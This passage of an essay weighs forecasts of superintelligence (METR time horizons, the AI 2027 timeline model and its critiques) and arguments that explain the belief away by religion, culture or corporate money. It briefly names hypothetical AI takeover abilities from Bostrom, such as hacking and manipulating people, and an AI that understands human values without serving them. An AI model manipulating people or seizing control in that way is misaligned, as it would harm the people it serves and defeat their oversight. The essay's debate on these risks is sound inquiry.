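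Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that no process can grow forever, but calls the S-curve slogan "an annoying AI talking point" because the people who use it rarely say where growth will stop. According to Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling*, he lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. United Nations demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilise, energy forecasters kept underestimating solar power, and a Wharton paper fitted an S-curve to METR's own chart just before the next model appeared.

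Alexander chose examples that suit his argument. Airliners got steadily faster until about 1960 and have flown at roughly the same speed since, because of cost rather than physics. And if nobody can say where growth will stop, nobody can be sure that it will continue far beyond human ability. His reply rebuts critics who are confident that progress will stop soon, but it doesn't justify confidence in a predicted date.

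A critic can make a stronger case by naming what would cause a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can easily spend ten times as much, but one that already spends half can at most double it without a bigger budget. This is a reason to expect a slowdown at a particular time. It hasn't happened so far, although 2027 remains. To come before AI can do month-long tasks, it would have to come within about seven months.

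### The timeline model behind "AI 2027"

METR's chart doesn't mark superintelligence, so a forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon would be enough. *AI 2027* forecast an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", which can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In one of two methods, its forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, guessed how fast it would grow, and calculated when it would cross a threshold. Eli Lifland set the threshold at tasks that take ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. They then added a few months for costs to fall, and moved the date earlier to allow for AI's help with research.

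The physicist and blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the method and its computer code. His main objection concerned the shape of the growth curve. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling every 4.5 months. They gave another 40% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that 3.65. Like Good's machines that keep halving their design time, this infinite series has a finite sum:

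4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

With t in months, the horizon is:

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58

When t reaches 45, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that the equation produces nonsense, such as the time horizon with an imaginary part that titotal got for 2030. He accepts that a curve can be a useful approximation before it breaks down, but he objects that the date of the breakdown depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. A model that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would still reach a trillion years within 45 months.

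The basic calculation, before the adjustments for cost and for AI's help, shows how much the 10% matters:

| How long doublings take | Months until 1.5-month tasks | Months until 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Each 5% less than the last | 36 | 51 |
| Each 10% less than the last | 29 | 37 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference moves the date by more than two years with ordinary exponential growth and by about eight months on the fastest curve. The forecasters let most of their inputs vary between simulations, but they fixed the 10% and the 15-minute starting point. A Reddit user changed the starting point to 15 nanoseconds and reran the code. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

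titotal doubted the team's argument that longer tasks need fewer new skills, so that going from one month to two is easier than going from one day to two. The internet is full of tutorials for short jobs but has very few for year-long projects. The team also expected the trend to speed up because companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this was a reason to expect the opposite, since if companies had held older models longer before release, part of the apparent speed-up came from the shrinking delay.

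Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. Lifland agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and in June 2025 he released a new version of the model that no longer fixed the 10%. titotal thought most of his own objections still applied. The team replied that the model was flawed but less bad than any alternative, and that publishing it let other people find the flaws, as titotal had. Other readers were divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal for the substance of his critique but argues that he sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the critique phenomenal but says models like this one are still useful. Its author had already set the probability of the faster curve to about zero when he tested the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

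titotal was right about the curve. Anyone who believed in a superhuman coder by 2027 because hundreds of simulated futures pointed there was mostly trusting one unexplained 10%. A bad derivation can still give a good date, though, and the growth since then fits neither side perfectly. It has been faster than one doubling every 4.5 months, as the team's faster curve predicted. But by November 2026 that curve required a doubling every 2.5 months, and the reported figure is 3.6.

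The team has since become more critical of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

### What the sceptics got wrong

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the risks of the coming century. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. According to Williams, the superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Specialists in the tournament did only a little better, at 8.6%.

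A single miss proves little, because someone who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. But questions about AI progress are related, and a forecaster who underestimates one ability will probably underestimate others. The result also shows that a good forecasting record in politics and economics doesn't guarantee a good one in a field where the trend is this steep.

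Pinker has made fewer testable statements, and Alexander has collected them. Alexander says Pinker already thought in 2019, when GPT-2 was new, that AI was unlikely to become much more intelligent. In 2022 they argued about whether larger models would correctly answer questions that GPT-3 often got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander expected that they would, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 answered them easily. In 2023 Pinker said that AI couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

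Pinker was wrong about which AI mistakes would last and, on METR's measure, about exponential growth. However, Alexander is an opponent of Pinker's, and he reads the statements as one forecast repeated three times. Pinker's deeper claim was that engineers would keep building better tools without ever reaching an all-purpose superintelligence. His failed predictions don't refute that claim, but he had used the AI mistakes as evidence for it, and that evidence no longer holds.

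Some sceptics have understated what AI could already do. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, called language models "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math" that December, five months after the Olympiad result. Donovan's main argument, which doesn't depend on that description, is that people who predict superintelligence can miss a deadline without losing credibility because nobody has agreed how to measure it. By then, Donovan argues, governments may already have moved money away from education and clean energy.

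Cegłowski's record is better than Pinker's. On Idle Words in 2016, he described AI as huge amounts of data poured into fairly simple neural networks, which also fits how OpenAI built GPT-3 four years later. Many people who worried about superintelligence at the time understood these systems less well and expected something more like a carefully designed reasoner with a goal written into it. But Cegłowski wrongly concluded that AI of this kind offered nothing for a self-improving machine to work on. In 2026, AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors.

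### What the believers got wrong

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and later forecasts have also been too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two. In 2025 the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress, and that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this hadn't happened. He wrote that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several very large models without any big jump in ability, though the horizon had doubled about every 135 days, perhaps 50% faster than before.

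Kokotajlo has the most impressive record among the believers. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI that Williams says has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo correctly expected companies to build ever larger language models, people to get used to talking with AI assistants, and America to restrict sales of chips to China. He underestimated how soon AI would play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, at a high level. He thought it would match expert players in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was beating most human players by late 2022. He also overestimated the effect of AI propaganda, which he expected to help split the internet into separate ideological territories. That hasn't happened on the scale he described.

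A story is hard to score as a forecast because its writer gives no probabilities and friendly readers decide which details count. People also remember this one partly because it did well, and have forgotten many others. Even so, few critics wrote anything in 2021 that describes 2026 half as well.

His next scenario, *AI 2027*, was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments the scenario fits into a year take about 18 months. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. By July 2026, new data had raised the figure to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing this assessment, and very few of their critics have made forecasts precise enough to be graded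 the same way.

Their expected dates have also moved considerably. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 at the end of 2025 to mid-2028 by April 2026. The team had shortened its estimate of the doubling time, and Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Forecasters should revise their views when they learn something, but the second change came from one man's impression of one model, which shows how much a date that looks calculated depends on judgement.

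### Where the forecasts stand now

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

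Their main reason was METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. They therefore kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for replacing the best researchers was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

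The February date deserves the least weight. When an event falls that far outside a model's predictions, either the world is moving faster than expected or the model is wrong, and keeping only the most extreme runs assumes that the model is right. Lifland's team looked for errors in the model and reached no firm conclusion. The evidence also comes from only one company, and METR says that much of what it saw there had several plausible interpretations. Cotra reached a similar conclusion from the same report, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her agreement with Lifland's team comes partly from shared evidence, so it shouldn't count as an independent forecast.

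### Right about the machines, untested about the world

All the forecasts that have been settled so far were about what AI can do, and the believers have done better on these than most of their critics. That record is a good reason to listen to them about what AI will do next year, but a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, which also depends on what goals AI systems have and whether people can control them. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave 3%. The Olympiad result shows that both groups underestimated AI's abilities, so both figures may be too low. But forecasters who badly underestimated how soon AI would solve Olympiad problems could still be right that it is unlikely to cause extinction.

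Forecasts of rapid transformation are equally untested. A horizon of a working week describes performance on software tasks, and neither METR's chart nor Kokotajlo's 2021 story shows how long hospitals, builders or courts would take to reorganise around machines that can do such work. Nobody has a good forecasting record on that question yet, because it is too early to tell whether the century of progress that believers predict within a decade will happen.

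Williams thinks the best remaining sceptical arguments are that self-improvement may be slower than the believers expect, that superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and that the world may change more gradually. These arguments concern speed and scale rather than direction, and he calls the believers "directionally correct".

None of these arguments is decisive, so the believers might be right about the speed too. Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions, even among people who share his doubts.

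## Explaining the belief by religion, money or culture

Some critics explain why people believe in superintelligence instead of assessing the forecasts. They attribute the belief to religion, Silicon Valley culture, or the money that AI companies can make from the idea. These explanations are attractive partly because they let readers dismiss the belief without forming an opinion on technical questions such as growth exponents. Whether that is justified depends on when the origin of a belief is evidence about its truth, which can be worked out fairly precisely with Bayes' rule.

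### A god for atheists

Under the heading "Religion 2.0" on Idle Words, Cegłowski calls the belief in superintelligence a religion that atheists can join. They imagine building a machine with God's powers, so they don't have to accept God at the start. The machine would know everything and could do anything. It would be kind if its programmers had made no mistakes, and otherwise it would be the Devil. In his account, believers have to act at once and need money.

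Cegłowski also lists four ways the machine could make people immortal. It might invent medicine that keeps bodies young, scan brains and run them on computers, or rebuild the dead from the memories of people who knew them. And if the world is already a computer simulation, whoever runs it may keep backups.

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, began to notice apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s. Predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others led him to write *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jews and Christians took comfort from apocalyptic prophecies in times of persecution. Geraci told the Associated Press, in a story Value The Markets reprinted as *AI Apocalypse?*, that God was promising them a new world and "a glorious new body" to live in it. Kurzweil's readers also expect a new world, and hope to live in it as software that doesn't age.

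The comparison to religion fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, including the people who predicted it. It is hard to see how a prediction with no reward for believers would comfort them, though it may still give them a sense of importance.

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven (2025) describes belief in AGI as involving magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a wish for transcendence. He argues that the belief draws money and talent away from more tangible problems and serves the companies that promote it. Some of the culture fits this description. In *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender note that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office.

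A conspiracy theory usually concerns a group that hides its plans, though, and AI companies announce theirs. OpenAI's charter commits it to building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Heaven's comparison is more useful as a warning about beliefs that no failure can refute, such as belief in an AGI that nobody has defined. Hanna and Bender note that Mark Zuckerberg has admitted having no short definition of AGI. But a forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks by a stated date can fail, and several of Kokotajlo's forecasts have. The criticism therefore applies only to some believers, and a reader has to examine their predictions to tell which.

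In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who writes on technology and security, says the excitement about AGI is "white hot, and that makes me suspicious". Such suspicion is a good reason to examine claims about AGI. Ruby Thelot goes further in Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), which compares warnings about AI with older visions of chaos followed by peace. Because the two are so similar, Thelot thinks the AI warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties.

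By the same reasoning, people could have dismissed the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built it, said the first test had reminded him of a line from the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, about becoming Death, the destroyer of worlds. People use religious language when something seems powerful enough to end the world, whether or not it is. Graves made a similar point for MIRI, that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and medicine can actually do it. Nobody could tell which one works by comparing the promises, so people have to look at the arguments and the results.

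### Monsters in their own image

Cegłowski also thinks that believers start to imitate the machine they fear, which he calls "AI cosplay", after the hobby of dressing up as fictional characters. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that an AI would need to take over the world, including strategic planning, hacking and manipulating people. Cegłowski suspects that believers in Silicon Valley treat this as a to-do list. His favourite example in 2016 was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman had teams trying to reinvent cities and was quietly working to influence the American election. Cegłowski had also seen rationalists call people they thought ineffective "non-player characters", the term for computer-controlled figures in video games.

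He compares these believers to nine-year-olds camping in the garden who cast their own shadows on the side of the tent with torches and mistake them for a monster. Ted Chiang makes a similar argument about technology companies in his BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI whose only task is to pick strawberries. To pick more of them, it redesigns itself, destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies pursue a single goal just as relentlessly, because they want to grow exponentially, crush their competitors and own the market. He thinks such companies lack insight, which in psychiatry means the ability to recognise that something is wrong with oneself. In his view, the billionaires who fear superintelligence have unconsciously "created a devil in their own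 image".

Engineers who have worked on software that maximises screen time have seen a system optimise a number that none of its makers cares about for its own sake. This could explain why the paperclip maximiser seemed plausible to people in the industry when others found it ridiculous. But if they find it plausible because they have built small versions of it, this explanation also gives some reason to trust their judgment.

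In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru ask why so many researchers treat AGI as an obvious goal. Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to extend human life and abilities through technology, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. The other movements share members and hopes with these two. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century campaign to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and that some of its prejudices survive among people who build AI.

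People can use an idea without sharing the motives of those who developed it. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and scientists with no sympathy for eugenics still use their methods. The history of eugenics matters when someone proposes to decide what an improved humanity should be like, because that is a question about values, and eugenicists answered it terribly. It matters much less to a forecast of when AI can do a researcher's job.

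Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a system with a defined task, such as reading X-rays, because they know what counts as a failure, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with defined tasks instead. Graves, writing from inside the movement they criticise, made much the same recommendation.

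Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. We can't use it to predict what a person wants to do about AI, or to explain why people disagree about it, because it covers people on both sides. Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to create the rationalist community, wants governments to stop AI development, while others who share his hopes of immortality and space travel are spending billions on it.

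Graves replied to the charge of cosplay that he wasn't sure people interested in AI safety were any more manipulative than other programmers or mathematicians. He also doubted that it mattered, since nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security by asking whether they liked the physicist Leo Szilard's temperament. He is right about Szilard, but the character of the people who build AI has some effect on how dangerous it will be. If a company's leaders think most people are background characters, they may train and release their models with little concern for those people. A reader who discussed Chiang's essay on Alexander's blog thought that capitalism might be the main part of the AI problem, because the companies most likely to build a self-improving machine put money first. In that case, the builders' motives would be a reason to worry more about AI.

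### Explaining away black holes

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander partly accepts Chiang's comparison. He agrees that companies are optimisers, as superintelligent machines would be: systems that push hard towards one result and ignore whatever doesn't contribute to it. Everyone at Facebook knows that users value their friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander thinks a superintelligence would probably also know what people value and have no incentive to act on it.

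He objects to using the likeness between companies and AI as evidence that nobody needs to fear AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in important ways, but it would be strange to conclude that stars are the real power plants and that nobody will ever build the other kind. If anything, the likeness supports the believers' case. A company that harms people even though its employees wish them well shows that something can understand human values without serving them.

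Alexander then applies Chiang's method to scientific discoveries. Scientists would have imagined black holes, stars that suck up everything around them, because superstar physicists such as Einstein help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities. Nuclear physicists would have believed in chain reactions because they were living in one, in which a discovery about atoms led to a letter to President Roosevelt, then to a secret project and finally to the destruction of two cities. Watson and Crick would have imagined a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. Each explanation sounds about as clever as the one about billionaires and strawberries, but black holes, chain reactions and the double helix are all real.

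Alexander is wary of such explanations because of his work as a psychiatrist. In his example, a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, and an amateur therapist suggests that she secretly hates them herself and finds it easier to attribute the feeling to him. Sometimes the husband turns out to have been abusing the children. The therapist could have come up with the same interpretation whether or not the woman was right about her husband, so it should not have reassured anyone that the children were safe.

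Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. They said Chiang was writing about capitalism and used the billionaires' nightmare to show what was wrong with it. An argument that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons as AI doesn't require AI to be safe. They were right about Chiang's main interest, but he also dismissed the fear of superintelligence. Another reader identified his direct argument for dismissing it, that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could equally well imagine it as a kind genie or as a mathematician lost in abstract theorems. Someone else replied that if the machine could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would lead someone to suppose that most of them were safe to live with.

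The parody has a limit. Physicists believe in black holes because astronomers have observed stars orbiting something massive and invisible, so Einstein's funding isn't needed to explain the belief. A psychological explanation is redundant once the evidence accounts for a belief. For superintelligence, the evidence accounts for some parts of the belief much better than others. People who think AI will soon do a researcher's job can cite METR's measurements, but those who are almost certain that it will then kill everyone have nothing comparable to cite. That leaves more room for temperament, religion or a community's habits to explain their certainty.

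Alexander also says that Chiang blames the wrong place. Bostrom worked at Oxford, Yudkowsky was, as far as Alexander remembers, living in Chicago, and David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking took the danger seriously before the tycoons did. This is a good answer to the claim that billionaires invented the fear, but it doesn't explain why the idea later spread so far, and many other ideas from philosophy departments never attracted a billionaire's support.

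### Whether the warnings are good for business

O'Sullivan thinks money explains the belief's spread. In his account, talk of superintelligence grew out of the Cold War think tanks where strategists treated thought as calculation. A small group of futurists then took it up, and it became influential when donors linked to effective altruism paid for research institutes and helped believers into government. It also suited executives. If a company is creating humanity's last invention, investors may forgive it for not making a profit, and if the invention is dangerous, the public needs responsible people to build it first. He concedes that the futurists' abstract work clarified real questions about control and long-term risk.

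He calls the result the manufacture of inevitability. Executives say AGI is coming whether anyone likes it or not, so investors and researchers join the companies building it, and the money makes the prediction more likely to come true. Forecasters usually put human-level AI five to twenty years away, which he says is near enough to justify spending now but too far off for anyone to be held to the forecast soon. That was a fair description of several decades of forecasts, but it doesn't fit the AI Futures Project, which now expects AI to replace the best researchers in 2027, a forecast that can be checked very soon.

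O'Sullivan's main example is the fight over OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. O'Sullivan concludes that it was never about saving humanity. The people with money did win, but the directors had risked a very valuable company to remove its chief executive, which is hard to explain if everyone involved cared only about profit.

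Philip Ball, by contrast, thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, so that the danger seems to be evidence of their genius. He suspects the executives now believe the myth themselves. If so, their warnings are sincere rather than a marketing stunt. He says the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed and has little to do with probabilities. That may be right for a critic of the news coverage, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI has to consider the probabilities.

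The simplest version of the commercial explanation treats warnings of extinction as advertising. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) argued that the story was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, makes the related point that the people who talk most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along.

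Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of the accusation that AI safety serves corporate interests. Some people say that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, which implies that they are powerful enough to be useful. Others say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. For example, if new safety rules cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would have to close.

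Alexander calls all three explanations clearly false, first because experts outside the big companies worry just as much. He cites a large survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and names people who gave up money or influence to speak. Hinton left Google, and Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning the same year. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. By contrast, LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

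This is strong evidence against a plot, though Alexander overstates it slightly. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. People outside the companies may also have interests of their own. Many work for non-profits whose donors already believe in the danger, and these employees would find it awkward to stop believing in it. Readers therefore have some reason to be cautious about their claims, but a company's share price can't explain why they make them.

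Alexander's second reason is that the companies' leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to promote. On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei discussed with Yudkowsky and others how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in technology. By July 2017 he was at OpenAI, where he said on a podcast that its safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He was already worried that competing companies would neglect safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

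O'Sullivan unintentionally supplies another example. He quotes a 2014 post in which Musk recommended Bostrom's book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Musk helped to found OpenAI the following year. Critics can't dismiss these early statements as advertisements, because the products didn't exist yet. But money may still have had a subtler effect, one that didn't require anyone to lie. Of the people who feared superintelligence in 2014, some concluded that nobody should build it and others that they should build it first. Investors could give billions only to the second group, so its version of the fear became the famous one.

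Alexander's last reason for doubting such a plot is that it would be incredibly dumb. A company that tells the world its product might kill everyone invites governments to seize the product and customers to avoid it. The companies did not appear to benefit in September, when Donald Trump responded by calling fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Amodei, Altman and Musk had also endorsed ways to slow the most advanced work, which would restrict their own companies first. But companies sometimes make foolish plans, and a slowdown can benefit whoever is ahead when it starts.

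The economist Bruce Yandle described how people with sincere moral aims and people seeking profit can support the same law. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. A legislator had good reason to ask who would gain from the law. But the bootleggers' profits weren't evidence of whether alcohol was harmful, and the Baptists weren't conspiring with the bootleggers.

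Companies gain more clearly from the claim that superintelligence is near than from the claim that it is dangerous. Maréchal (2026) writes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that when Musk's SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, much of its pitch depended on the idea that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. Maréchal calls the beliefs behind the pitch cult-like. Hanna and Bender describe a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Trump also embraced the promise of superintelligence without the warning about its danger. Merchant reports that he told the United Nations on 22 September that America would officially call AI "Super Intelligence". This is a reason to discount companies' claims about when superintelligence will arrive more heavily than their claims about its danger.

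People who dismiss the danger also have interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to political groups financed by the AI industry, or to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups.

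Johnston concludes that the critics who accuse safety campaigners of running a paid influence operation could just as well be described as running one themselves. He admits that many safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the loudest critics had no known ties to the industry. His method can't show how many sceptics are paid, because he searched for accounts that were already pushing these attacks. A sudden rise in attacks after a resignation thread with 173 million views also needn't have been coordinated. But his findings make it hard to discredit only one side over its funding. AI companies paid for some of the warnings and some of the ridicule, so readers can't judge which is correct by whether someone was paid.

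### When a belief's origin is evidence

C. S. Lewis invented the character Ezekiel Bulver to mock the habit of explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. When Bulver was five, he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that arguing does not require refutation. But even if his mother was right about her husband's motives, his claim about triangles would still be true.

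Bayes' rule shows how much a belief's existence should count. Suppose a reader gives the superintelligence narrative a 10% chance of being true before learning that anyone believes it. Suppose also that a movement like the present one would arise with probability 0.9 if the narrative were true and 0.6 if it were false, because people often imagine the end of the world. In 1,000 such cases, the narrative is true in 100, and a movement arises in 90 of them. It is false in 900, and a movement arises in 540. The reader has now learned that there is a movement, so the probability is:

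90 / (90 + 540) = 14%

Other assumptions about how such movements arise give different results:

| Chance of a movement if the narrative is true | Chance of a movement if it is false | The reader's 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 5% |

The top row describes a reader who thinks that thousands of clever people would hardly ever make such a mistake. The movement's existence alone brings this reader's estimate to 50%. Cegłowski and Geraci can then point out how often people have believed in a coming paradise or catastrophe. If this persuades the reader to raise the probability of such a mistake from 0.1 to 0.6, their estimate falls from 50% to 14%. The religious explanation is useful here because it removes support that the reader had wrongly drawn from the number and intelligence of the believers.

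Even if the movement were just as likely either way, the estimate would only return to 10%. The reader held that estimate before hearing of any believers, so explaining why they believe can't lower it. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of evidence an undercutting defeater. Learning that a red lamp is shining on a red-looking wall means the colour is no longer a reason to think the wall is red, but it doesn't show that the wall is white.

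To lower the estimate below 10%, a critic has to show that the movement would have been *less* likely if the narrative were true, as in the bottom row. Cegłowski's visitors in robes are an example. If a UFO were on its way, astronomers would probably announce it, so a message that came only from a remote compound would be evidence against it. A critic can likewise argue that a real danger would have alarmed sober specialists as well as enthusiasts on blogs. That argument was easier to make in 2016, before people like Hinton and Bengio also expressed alarm.

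Graves illustrated his test for a useful argument with a clown doing sums. Mocking the clown works equally well whether he says 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 + 2 = 4, but showing that his claim implies 0 = 1 works only if he is wrong. By this standard, "it resembles a religion" is a strong objection only if false claims about enormous changes resemble religions more often than true ones do. Cegłowski could fairly reply that they do, since most people who have announced the end of the world were wrong. Graves himself grants that seeming strange or crankish should count somewhat against a claim at first.

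He thinks it should stop counting for much once a listener has heard the argument. Statisticians would say that the argument "screens off" the appearance:

P(claim is true, given the argument and the appearance) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

Readers can disregard who believes an argument only if they can judge the whole argument themselves. A mathematician who receives a proof in green ink from a stranger has reason to suspect a crank. The ink stops mattering if a computer checks every line and finds no error, but a mathematician who can't follow the proof or have it checked should stay suspicious. Similarly, readers can examine METR's data without caring who is religious about AI. They can't check what a superintelligence would want in the same way, so for that step it is still reasonable to ask what sort of people are convinced and whether they convinced one another.

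Anthropic profits from saying that AI is dangerous and would probably say so even if it weren't, so the company's word adds little evidence. Readers of drug trials are similarly cautious when the manufacturer has paid for the trial. But it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude from Anthropic's financial interest that AI can't be dangerous.

A person who speaks at their own expense deserves more trust, but mainly about their sincerity. Suppose a reader thinks an insider's warning is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If one in five sincere insiders would risk $2 million to speak freely, and only one in a hundred insincere ones would, then learning that Kokotajlo took that risk should raise the reader's confidence in his sincerity from 50% to about 95%. It should raise their confidence in his forecast much less, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs, as cult members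 may do when they give away their houses.

Outside checks are better evidence than sacrifices, because an outsider can disagree. Claude's estimate of its own share of Anthropic's research deserves less trust than METR's finding about the pace of progress there, since METR took no payment and was free to report that the pace had not changed. METR's finding still calls for a little caution, because Anthropic chose the researchers and redacted much of their evidence.

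## Who finds the argument persuasive

Cegłowski's subtitle, "The Idea That Eats Smart People", implies that cleverness or technical training makes people more likely to accept the argument. The fact that most believers are engineers doesn't show this, because engineers may also be more likely to have read the argument. Suppose 500 of 1,000 engineers and 20 of 1,000 lawyers have read it, and it convinces one in ten readers in each group. The result is 50 convinced engineers and two convinced lawyers, although both groups are equally easy to persuade. People also choose what to read, and an engineer who already suspects that machines might become dangerous is more likely to finish Bostrom's book.

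Existing surveys show how common the belief is among people with the most relevant training, but not whether training affects how persuasive people find the argument. Good evidence on that would come from comparing people with different kinds and amounts of training who had been equally exposed to the argument and hadn't chosen to read it.

### What AI researchers say when asked for a probability

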